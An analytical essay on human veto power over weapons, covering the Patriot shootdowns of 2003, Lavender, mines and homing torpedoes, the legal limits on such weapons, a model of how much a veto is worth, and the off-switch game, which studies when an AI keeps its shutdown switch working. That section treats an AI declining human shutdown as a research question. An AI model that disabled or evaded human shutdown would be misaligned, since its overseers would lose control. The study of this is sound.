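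The crew had few means of discovering the mistake. The Patriot system sent a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because of a power failure that its cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into this battery's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

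A minute might have been enough time to avoid shooting down the Tornado. The British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on recognising generic threats and included little on identifying false alarms. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed procedures and had not been negligent.

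The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado may not have failed to use a veto. The Ministry of Defence describes them as launching the missile, which sounds more like a mistaken approval. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, described Patriot's operating protocol during the invasion only as "largely automatic".

The second shootdown was a clearer failure of human supervision. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had responded by putting Patriot's launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. No missile could then launch until someone made a launcher ready, which in effect added an approval step. On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later traced to electromagnetic interference. Hawley writes that the tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers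 to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Central Command's account differs in one respect. It found that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). If Hawley is right, the director gave that order without realising that it amounted to permission to fire. Central Command also found that two batteries and the command centre had all taken the jet for a missile, and that each one's report made the others more confident. Their agreement was weak confirmation, because both batteries relied on the same type of system. A report from an aircraft or a different kind of radar would have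 been stronger evidence.

Patriot's error rate depends heavily on what one counts. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 or so sorties. But crews engaged only nine real missiles, so 2 of their 11 engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. A crew that had watched thousands of aircraft pass safely could reasonably think the system almost infallible, yet still face a substantial chance of error whenever the system reported a missile.

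The same figures show why it was hard to stay vigilant. About 60 Patriot fire units were deployed for 30 days, and they averaged about one engagement for every 160 days that a unit spent on duty. The general who asked for a study of the shootdowns described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Sharkey cites the Patriot shootdowns as errors caused by the demand for a fast veto. Time pressure contributed, but the official reviews also found other causes. The British board blamed overly broad criteria for classifying missiles, poor planning of flight routes and the missing communications equipment. The Defense Science Board criticised the identification system and the lack of shared information, and recommended giving operators more oversight and control. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, the US Army's research laboratory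 faulted designers for automating functions without considering the effect on operators, and crews for misusing the automation.

Such confusion still occurs. On 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 during a Houthi attack from Yemen. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that crew members mistook the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile, and that a Navy investigation found a chain of problems had led to the error.

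### Lavender and the 20-second approval

People can fail to catch a machine's mistakes even when their approval is required. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers had spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by Lavender, an Israeli military system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The magazine's sources, unnamed intelligence officers, said that officers often checked only that the target was a man.

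The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine every target independently. Kahn and colleagues think that the reports of decisions within seconds were likely incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. The 20-second figure is therefore disputed. Even if it is correct, it does not prove automation bias. The fault may lie with the procedure, because officers may check quickly when their commanders have told them that a quick check is enough.

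Lavender's targets required approval, which is a stronger safeguard than a veto. If officers approve targets after 20 seconds without seriously checking them, replacing approval with a veto would not make them check more carefully. It would also remove the limit that the speed of their approvals places on the number of strikes.

### When people wrongly overrule the machine

Operators can also stop an attack that should go ahead. In missile defence, that mistake may kill the people the weapon was protecting. During the 2003 invasion, Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened their assigned areas. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Hawley criticises the automatic mode but accepts that a large salvo could overwhelm people who supervise each shot too closely.

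The response to the shootdowns carried a similar risk. After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for crews to get permission. The crews launched no more missiles in that campaign, and by luck none were needed.

In a well-known case of people overruling a correct machine, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. The crew fired despite the machine's information, so human judgment cannot be assumed to err on the side of restraint.

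It is harder to say how often people reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets did so in 44% of trials and civilians in 45%, which would make wrong vetoes much more common than automation bias. These figures are probably too high. The result for cadets covers 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which they received AI advice. Those trials therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer, and a cadet who then kept that answer would be counted as rejecting its advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

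### The moral crumple zone

When an operator fails to stop a machine's mistake, investigators may blame the operator even if the design, training and orders made the failure likely. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

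The tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown came close to this position. Hawley reports that an army board recommended a formal reprimand for not aborting the missile after launch, saying there had been enough evidence to abort. Hawley thought this unfair because the board knew how the engagement had ended and because the crews had followed their army training. Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

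The director had some control, since the order to make the launchers ready set off the attack. But the army had chosen the automatic mode and taught its crews to trust it. A reprimand would have changed neither the equipment nor the training. The army later changed its procedures and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Even so, Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when operators met situations they had not trained for.

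## Which weapons already strike without a veto, and what limits them?

Many older weapons cannot be recalled after launch, so the operator's alertness and judgment no longer matter from that point. Most are simple systems with a known trigger, but they differ widely in how long they stay dangerous and over how large an area.

| Weapon | Trigger | How long it acts | Where it acts | How it goes wrong |
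|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land mine | Pressure or a tripwire | Years, unless it has a timer | One spot | Kills civilians after the soldiers have left |
| Sea mine | A ship's touch, magnetism or noise | Months to decades | Around its anchor | Breaks loose and drifts |
| T-5 homing torpedo | Propeller noise | 10 to 20 minutes | Up to about 9 km from launch | Turns on the vessel that fired it |
| Exocet anti-ship missile | A radar echo from a ship | A few minutes | A patch of sea near the expected target | Hits a different ship |
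| CBU-105 sensor-fuzed bomb | A vehicle's heat and outline | About a minute | About 460 by 150 metres | Hits a civilian vehicle, or leaves live warheads behind |
| Harpy drone | A radar signal | Up to two and a half hours | Wherever it can fly in that time | Hits a radar that has civilians beside it |

### Land and sea mines

A land mine reacts the same way to a soldier and a farmer, and it can still explode after the war ends. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarises the annual Landmine Monitor, reports that mines and other explosives left over from fighting killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. It gives the civilian share as at least 84%, or 5,078 people. Since 5,078 is only 73% of 6,929, the percentage presumably excludes casualties whose status was unrecorded. Half of the civilians whose age was known were children.

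Land mine casualties in Syria rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) links the rise to the many people who went home after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024. By then, many of the people who had laid the mines were gone, and they could not have switched the mines off even if they had stayed.

The worldwide total overstates the harm from mines alone because it also counts casualties from shells and bombs that failed to explode when fired or dropped. Improvised mines set off by their victims caused 1,530 of the casualties in 2025, more than any other type of device, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026). They caused 2,077 the year before, according to MAG's *2025 landmine monitor out now* (2025). Common Dreams, an American news site, puts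 the total recorded from 1999 to the Landmine Monitor's 2025 edition at 165,724 casualties, including 47,904 deaths.

A sea mine explodes when a ship touches it or its sensors pick up the ship's magnetism or noise. Most sea mines stay anchored where a navy chose to put them, but if the cable breaks, currents can carry the mine into waters the navy never meant to close. After the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, China, which had not fought in the war, estimated that stray mines had killed 500 to 600 of its people.

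### Homing torpedoes

A homing torpedo is dangerous for only minutes, but it steers itself, so it can attack a vessel that its crew never aimed at. Germany's T-5, which entered service in 1943, steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. The U.S. Navy's *Report on the Interrogation of Survivors from U-371* (1944) records what two captured submariners said about it. The T-5 detected noise up to 30 degrees to either side of its course and, in the best conditions, from three kilometres away. One prisoner gave its speed as 24.5 knots and its range as eight to nine kilometres. At that speed, it would cover its range in 11 or 12 minutes, but the prisoners also gave running times of 17 to 22 minutes, so some of these figures must be wrong.

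The less senior prisoner described a trial in Danzig Bay in the summer of 1942. A rescue vessel, the Holzapfel, fired T-5s at a 5,000-ton target ship, the Freiburg, from two to three kilometres away. The torpedoes ran 12 metres deep, so they passed under the ship. Each one continued for 500 or 600 metres, turned round and passed under the Freiburg again, repeating this until the end of its run. At one point the Freiburg stopped, and the torpedo headed for the Holzapfel, presumably because it was now the nearest ship with turning propellers.

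The torpedo followed propeller noise, as designed, but the noise now came from the wrong ship. Submarine captains therefore dived after firing if they feared the target might stop, and the German command ordered crews to go down to 60 metres and keep silent. U-862 had to crash-dive to escape its own T-5, and U-972 may have sunk after one hit it, though nobody has confirmed this. The prisoners had also heard of a captain whose second T-5 chased his first after he fired them in quick succession.

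Torpedoes without homing could also circle back. In October 1944, one sank the American submarine Tang, which had fired it. The crew saw it coming but could not stop it. Many modern torpedoes trail a thin wire that lets the crew redirect them or shut them down, at least until the wire breaks.

### Missiles and sensor-fuzed munitions

A person usually chooses the target of a fire-and-forget missile before launch. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, give the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too distant to see. The pilot may have only seconds to decide, depends entirely on sensors and computers for information, and lets the missile guide itself. Horowitz and Scharre still consider the pilot to have "meaningful human control", a disputed standard for how much control people must keep over the use of force.

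However, the missile may not hit the target the person chose. In May 1982, Argentine pilots fired two Exocet missiles at British ships near the Falkland Islands. An Exocet covers 40 kilometres in about two minutes and uses its own radar to find a ship on the final stretch. British warships put up decoys, and the attack instead hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a merchant ship carrying military supplies, killing 12 people.

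No one can take back an accidental launch either. In September 1982, the Danish frigate Peder Skram accidentally launched a Harpoon anti-ship missile, which flew 34 kilometres and exploded among summer cottages that happened to be empty. More recent versions of the Harpoon let a person control the final attack, as Saxon notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016).

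With sensor-fuzed munitions, people choose an area and the weapon finds the targets inside it. The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 small warheads, which scan the ground for the heat and outline of a vehicle. A warhead that finds a match fires at it, and one that finds nothing should destroy itself within seconds. A bus with a warm engine may match as closely as an army truck. The self-destruct mechanism can also fail, and in 2015 some of these warheads lay unexploded in Yemen after Saudi-led air strikes.

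### Harpy and Harop

Harpy, the Israeli radar-hunting drone, searches for much longer than a missile does. Saxon therefore concludes that the last human decision is to launch it, not to attack a particular target. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, disagreed in emails to Saxon in June 2015, writing that there was "always a man-in-the-loop" when its systems acquired targets, and that its current systems had no such loitering mode.

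This contradicts the company's advertising of Harpy as a fire-and-forget weapon that operates autonomously while "detecting, engaging and destroying" enemy radars. The advertising is more convincing because Harpy homes in on a signal and sends no pictures to anyone. The emails may have referred to newer products.

Harop, a later drone from the same company, carries a camera and a two-way data link. Its operator can watch the target during the dive and abort the attack; the drone then climbs away and can attack again. If a radar stood in a school playground, a Harop operator might see the children, whereas a Harpy would dive on the radar regardless. But Harop can also home in on radar signals by itself, so whether its operator has a veto depends on which mode it is in and whether the data link is working.

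The camera also greatly widens the choice of targets. Harpy can attack only things that emit a radar signal, which rules out homes, cars and almost everything else civilians own, whereas an operator of the later Harop can pick any of them. Harop therefore gives people a veto but lacks Harpy's narrow trigger, so its safety depends more on the operator's judgment.

### The SGR-A1 sentry gun

It is unclear whether South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun can fire without human approval. The arms maker Samsung Techwin developed it with Korea University for the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas, and had prototypes by 2006. Its cameras can detect people about four kilometres away by day and two at night. The system treats anyone in the zone as an enemy and prompts them for a spoken access code. Without the code, the gun can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use a machine gun.

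In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Navy, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) wrote that either a soldier or the robot itself could fire the gun. A Samsung Techwin spokesperson denied this in 2010, saying that the robots could watch automatically but not fire automatically. Saxon later included South Korea among the countries whose border weapons can detect people and respond with lethal force, but relied on a news report from 2006, when the gun was still a prototype. The company knew its product best but had a reason to play down a controversial feature. Both accounts could be true if the gun had an automatic mode that the army did not use or that the company later removed.

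An operator can reportedly override the gun, so even in an automatic mode it would be a supervised weapon, unlike a mine. Speed also matters less than in missile defence, because a person takes more than 20 minutes to walk two kilometres, which is usually long enough for a soldier to look at the picture and approve or refuse a shot.

### Where people exercise control instead

People who use a weapon they cannot recall have to control it before they launch or lay it, by knowing what will set it off and choosing where and when to use it. A submarine captain who fires a T-5 at a convoy in mid-ocean can be fairly sure that every propeller within nine kilometres belongs to an enemy ship or a German submarine. In a busy strait, the same torpedo might hit a neutral ferry. The captain's control therefore depends on knowing which vessels are nearby and on no others arriving before the torpedo stops.

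Land mines differ from the other weapons mainly in how long those facts must hold. Someone who lays a mine on a path may know who walks there this week, but cannot know who will in ten years. Knowing what triggers the mine does little to help once the user no longer knows who might set it off.

Enemies can also exploit a known trigger. Allied ships towed noisemakers to draw T-5s away from their propellers. Radar crews can switch off their sets when they expect a Harpy. But the same predictability can help civilians, since people can fence off a minefield or keep ships out of a mined channel.

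Many of these weapons also carry a single warhead, so one error can destroy only one target. Horowitz and Scharre point out that a failure in an autonomous weapon could lead it to attack a large number of wrong targets, which a single torpedo cannot do. However, if an army lays 10,000 mines that all share the same weakness, the limit on each one protects people much less.

### Legal substitutes for recall

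Governments regulated weapons beyond anyone's control long before computers. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 forbids drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control. It also requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed their target. These rules rely on a mechanism, rather than a human command, to stop the weapon.

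The rule on torpedoes is easier to apply to one that runs in a straight line than to a T-5, which passed under its target, turned round and tried again. It is unclear when such a torpedo has missed. Another article, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, forbids laying contact mines off enemy coasts and ports solely to intercept commercial shipping. A navy can easily evade that rule by claiming a second purpose.

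*1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history of the treaty, finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war and effectively leaves out modern mines that react to a ship without contact. The convention still influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their general practice.

The CCW's Amended Protocol II, the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), applies the same idea to land mines and sets numerical limits. When an army scatters antipersonnel mines from aircraft or artillery, at most 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that disables it, such as a battery that runs down, so that at most one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If an army scattered 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 could remain after 30 days, and at most 10 could still work after 120 days.

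Antipersonnel mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the same standard, unless the army fences and marks the area, monitors it and clears the mines before leaving. The protocol also lets soldiers use mines that throw fragments in one direction without a fence for up to 72 hours, if the unit that placed them stays close by and keeps civilians out. The soldiers' presence partly substitutes for a veto, because they can at least turn people back.

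These rules have large gaps. An army that loses the area to an enemy attack no longer has to maintain the fence. Governments could delay the self-destruction rules for older mines by up to nine years. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires self-destruction or a similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible". States tried to limit how long such mines stay active but had reached no consensus by 2006, according to a document published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Even a mine that complies fully can kill a child on the day it lands, because the timer limits only how long the mine is dangerous.

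The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions treats sensor-fuzed weapons similarly. It exempts a munition that contains fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, seeks a single target, and can both destroy and deactivate itself electronically. An artillery shell that releases two such submunitions can qualify, but the CBU-105, with its 40 warheads, does not.

### The mine ban and the withdrawals from it

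Most governments eventually decided that timers and fences were not enough for antipersonnel mines. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits mines that a person sets off by presence, proximity or contact, but not mines that a soldier detonates by command. Treaty members may therefore use the American Claymore, which sprays steel balls in one direction, if a soldier fires it but not if a tripwire does. In effect, the treaty requires human approval for this type of weapon.

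The treaty has 162 members, and 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. But in 2025 and 2026, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland became the first countries to withdraw, citing the threat from Russia. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty during its war with Russia. Human Rights Watch, a founding member of the campaign behind the ban, considers this unlawful and says Ukraine remains bound.

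Among the countries that left, Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Clearance destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), so Poland alone intends to acquire about 130 times as many as were destroyed that year.

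These governments find weapons that work without an operator useful because a small army cannot watch every kilometre of a long border. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, counts their withdrawals among the difficulties surrounding the UN talks on autonomous weapons. A government that gives up an existing ban because of a military threat seems unlikely to accept a new one while the threat lasts.

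### Were these weapons acceptable without a veto?

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015) that autonomous weapons were already in use and had drawn little criticism. Crootof thought this weakened the claim that such weapons are inherently unlawful, and made a ban less likely because states rarely give up weapons they already have. Saxon also accepts that autonomous weapons, such as automatic ship defences, have arguably been in use for decades, but wants designers to slow them down enough for people to apply judgment and law while the weapons are operating.

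Crootof's argument works well against the view that every weapon without a veto is illegal, since states have used homing torpedoes and fire-and-forget missiles for generations without banning them. It is weaker as a defence of any particular new weapon, because states can ban weapons they have long used. Armies laid antipersonnel mines for most of the twentieth century before most governments banned them. The weapons that escaped a ban generally act for minutes, and militaries aim them mainly at ships, aircraft and vehicles, which are easier to recognise than an enemy soldier among civilians. Similar limits may not be enough for an intelligent system, since its users may not know everything that will trigger it.

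States may also have accepted some of these weapons because nobody could yet build recallable versions. In 1907, no navy could have sent a stop command to a drifting mine. As recall became practical, designers added it to torpedoes, the Harpoon missile and a radar-hunting drone, the Harop, which suggests that militaries value a veto when it has few drawbacks. In Ukraine, however, jamming makes radio links unreliable, and both armies have adopted drones that can finish an attack without them.

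## Why should a missing veto matter more when the system is intelligent?

Nobody can call off a T-5 torpedo or a V2U drone after launch, but the drone may seem more worrying because learned software picks its target. One argument for that reaction has three premises:

1. A veto is worth the bad strikes it prevents.
2. Bad strikes are more numerous or more severe when a weapon's results spread widely around what its users expected.
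3. Intelligent systems have a wider spread of results than simple ones.

If all three are true, a missing veto matters more when the system is intelligent, provided the weapons are otherwise alike. A large bomb with a crude fuse can still do more harm than an intelligent drone carrying a grenade.

In this argument, a bad strike is one that does more harm than good. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes how an American airman prevented one. On 17 April 1999, during the Kosovo war, the weapons officer of an F-15E was using an infrared camera in a missile's nose to steer it towards the reported position of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer turned the missile into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and no identifiable radar. If the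 target had been a radar, as headquarters expected, the power to turn the missile away would have brought no benefit on that flight.

### Prediction and correction

The argument draws most on the 2016 work of Scharre, who treats the risk of an autonomous weapon as a combination of how likely it is to behave differently from what its operator intended and how much damage it does before someone corrects it. People can control such a weapon by predicting its behaviour and using it only where it will work, or by correcting it when it goes wrong. A submarine captain who fires a T-5 torpedo relies entirely on prediction. If a weapon is hard to predict and nobody can stop it, its users have neither kind of control.

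Scharre thinks that a more sophisticated system can take account of more variables and so cope with more situations, but that even well-trained operators find it harder to predict what it will do in a given situation. Such a system may behave safely and predictably in almost all conditions while its users remain unsure where the exceptions lie.

Ordinary software already fails in ways its testers did not foresee. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line, which nobody had thought to test. Scharre cites industry estimates that even rigorously tested code has at least one error in every 10,000 lines. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, which would mean at least 2,000 errors. Errors in learned software are harder to find, because engineers cannot read its rules and look for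 the faulty one.

### Accidents in complex systems

Scharre also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed a theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The theory concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019) explains that no single operator of a complex system can immediately foresee the consequences of an action. When a system is also tightly coupled, one step follows another with so little slack that a failure spreads before people can contain it.

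At Three Mile Island, a leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it. Another valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this happened within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

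The operators had the authority and the controls to intervene, but did not know what was wrong. A weapon's operator can be in the same position. Complexity increases the time needed to assess a problem, and tight coupling reduces the time available.

The theory does not predict how often accidents will happen, and people disagree about which accidents it covers. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, defines a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to play safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and set off a cascade. Scharre counts the 2011 Fukushima meltdown as an example, but Perrow does not, because the plant's owner had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis.

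The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are also doubtful examples by Perrow's definition, although Scharre uses them to show that the theory applies to weapons. The Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and that nobody had properly fixed it. Better management might have prevented at least the loss of the Tornado.

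Good management can reduce accidents in complex military systems. Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. It then introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE, and by 2003 no submarine certified under the programme had been lost. Scharre doubts that many armed forces could apply such standards to all their autonomous weapons, and notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents.

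A safeguard can also cause accidents by making the system more complex. Princeton University Press's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Similarly, the precaution that Patriot commanders took after losing the Tornado contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. A veto is a safeguard too, and a badly designed one could confuse its operators in the same way.

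### The value of a veto in numbers

A simple calculation can illustrate why the spread of results matters. Its numbers are made up and do not describe any real weapon.

Let *u* be the net value of a strike, its military benefit minus the harm it does, in arbitrary units. A stopped strike has a value of 0, so *u* measures how much better or worse striking is than not striking. In missile defence, for example, the value of a sound shot includes the ship it saves. Suppose *u* follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, so that about two-thirds of strikes fall within one *s* of the mean.

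A perfect veto stops every strike with a negative *u* and no others. It turns each of those negative values into 0, so its average saving per strike, *L*, is the probability of a bad strike multiplied by the average harm of a bad strike. For a normal distribution, this works out as:

*L = s·φ(m/s) − m·Φ(−m/s)*

Here *φ(x)* is the height of the standard bell curve (mean 0, spread 1) at *x*, and *Φ(x)* is the area under that curve to the left of *x*. A strike is bad if it falls more than *m/s* spreads below the mean, so *Φ(−m/s)* is the share of bad strikes.

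A real operator misses some bad strikes and stops some good ones. Suppose the operator stops 80% of the bad strikes and wrongly stops 5% of the good ones. Without any veto, the average strike is worth *m*. Removing all the bad strikes would raise this to *m + L*, which is therefore what the good strikes contribute. The operator adds:

*0.8L − 0.05(m + L)*

The table gives the results for a weapon whose average strike is worth 1.

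| Spread *s* | Share of strikes that are bad | Average harm of a bad strike | Saving from a perfect veto, *L* | Gain from the imperfect operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.19 | 0.004 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.53 | 0.08 | +0.01 |
| 2 | 31% | 1.28 | 0.40 | +0.25 |

When the spread rises from 0.5 to 2, bad strikes become about 14 times as common and 7 times as harmful, so a perfect veto becomes more than 90 times as valuable. At a spread of 0.5, the imperfect operator makes outcomes slightly worse, because there is little harm to prevent and each wrongly stopped strike loses some value. At a spread of 2, the same operator adds a quarter of the value of an average strike.

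To help at all when the spread is 2, an operator must be at least 3.5 times as likely to stop a bad strike as a good one. This minimum rises to 13 times at a spread of 1 and about 237 times at 0.5, which hardly anyone could achieve. The operator in the example is 16 times as likely to stop a bad strike as a good one.

These results assume that the operator's error rates are the same for slightly bad strikes and disastrous ones, although a disaster might be easier to recognise. They also assume that these rates stay the same as the spread changes, whereas people tend to lose vigilance when a machine rarely fails.

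A bell curve probably doesn't fit a weapon that almost always works but occasionally fails badly. Suppose that 999 strikes in 1,000 are worth 1 each, and the other, which destroys an airliner, is worth −200. Bad strikes are far rarer than in any row of the table, but a perfect veto prevents an average loss of 0.2 per strike, about 47 times as much as at the spread of 0.5. Even if the operator wrongly stops 5% of good strikes, the veto is worth having if they catch at least a quarter of the disasters. Such a weapon might pass hundreds of tests without anyone discovering that it needed a veto.

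The calculation also puts military gains and civilian deaths on a single scale, which some people reject. *Robots and respect* accepts that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged, but argues that such targeting would still be wrong for reasons that do not depend on consequences. Anyone with that view could object to a missing veto even if *L* were zero.

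### The off-switch game

Research on building AI systems that people can switch off has produced the same formula. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) spells out the important assumption that the person knows how valuable the action would be and the robot does not.

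If the person always chooses correctly, a robot that shares the person's goals never does worse by waiting, because the person will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Suppose the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with a positive mean *m* and spread *s*. The advantage of waiting over acting at once is then exactly *L*, which grows as the robot becomes less certain and disappears if the robot is sure it is right.

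Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also allow for a person who makes mistakes. The advantage of waiting then becomes:

*s²·E[π′] − |m|·P(C)*

*P(C)* is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and *|m|* is the absolute value of the mean. Their product is the loss the robot would expect if the person pressed the switch at random. *π* is the probability that the person allows an action, given its value, and *E[π′]* is the average rate at which that probability rises as the action gets better. *E[π′]* is high if the person's choices closely follow the actions' actual value. The benefit of that judgment is multiplied by the square of the spread, so a fallible person can be worth consulting when the robot is very uncertain but not when it is nearly sure.

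Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car can be fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler has little idea whether it is driving badly, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result, that when the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. The toddler example shows that uncertainty alone is not enough.

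The off-switch game supports the idea that a veto is worth more when results are uncertain, but its *s* measures the robot's own uncertainty, while *s* in the weapons illustration measures how strikes actually turn out. The two can differ greatly if the software is overconfident. Scharre cites an experiment in which neural networks, a type of learned software, classified images that looked like static as animals with more than 99.6% confidence. If a drone asked its operator only about targets it was unsure of, it would attack a target it had misidentified with high confidence without asking.

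Existing drones do not decide whether to keep an off switch. Nobody could recall the V2U drones found in late 2025 because their makers had fitted no modem. The off-switch game is therefore more useful as advice to designers than as a description of current drones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that a robot becomes less useful if it has more doubt about its objective than the evidence justifies, especially if it has many actions to choose from.

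### A mine is predictable but blind

The premise that intelligent systems have a wider spread of results does not always hold. A land mine has one trigger and one response, so its mechanism is very predictable. Yet its results range from stopping an enemy soldier to killing a child, because the person who lays it does not know who will step on it. In the illustration, *s* would be large, so a veto over each explosion would be very valuable. The Mine Ban Treaty in effect requires something stronger than a veto, which is human approval.

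Intelligence could even narrow the range of a weapon's results. If a mine had a camera and software that could distinguish soldiers from children reasonably well, it would kill fewer children, although nobody could list everything the software might accept as a soldier. Its results would be closer to what its user intended than those of an ordinary mine, even though its mechanism would be harder to predict.

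The premise is more plausible if it compares weapons as militaries would use them. Simple weapons work acceptably where the signal that triggers them comes almost entirely from proper targets, such as propeller noise in an enemy convoy or the radar signal of an incoming missile. Militaries need more intelligent systems where no such signal exists, for example to find army trucks among civilian traffic. Scharre notes that a system must be more sophisticated to operate in a wider range of environments. The spread may therefore be wide because the task is hard, and an intelligent system may still handle that task better than a simple one would.

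### More discriminating machines

If AI makes weapons more accurate, a missing veto could matter less. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots could eventually be better than soldiers at sparing civilians. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure of a target. It can combine information from many sensors quickly, and fear or anger need not affect it. Arkin adds that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe, a tendency that may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

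Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq as evidence of how soldiers behave. About 10% reported mistreating civilians by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. About 17% agreed that all civilians should be treated as insurgents.

In terms of the illustration, Arkin expects a higher *m* and a smaller *s*. Suppose better software raises the value of an average strike from 1 to 1.5 and halves the spread from 2 to 1. The operator, who added 0.25 to the value of each strike by the older weapon, now subtracts about 0.05. The new weapon without a veto is worth 1.5 per strike, compared with 1.25 for the older one with its operator. An army that refused the new weapon because it lacked a veto would then cause more harm for the same military benefit.

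However, Arkin mainly compares robots with soldiers, rather than the same robot with and without a veto. An operator watching a screen far from the fighting is not in the position of a frightened soldier, and could have the power to stop attacks without the power to start them. Much of the misconduct in the survey, such as kicking people, has little to do with choosing targets. The survey is therefore weak evidence that a veto would do harm, although it is good evidence that soldiers behave badly in war.

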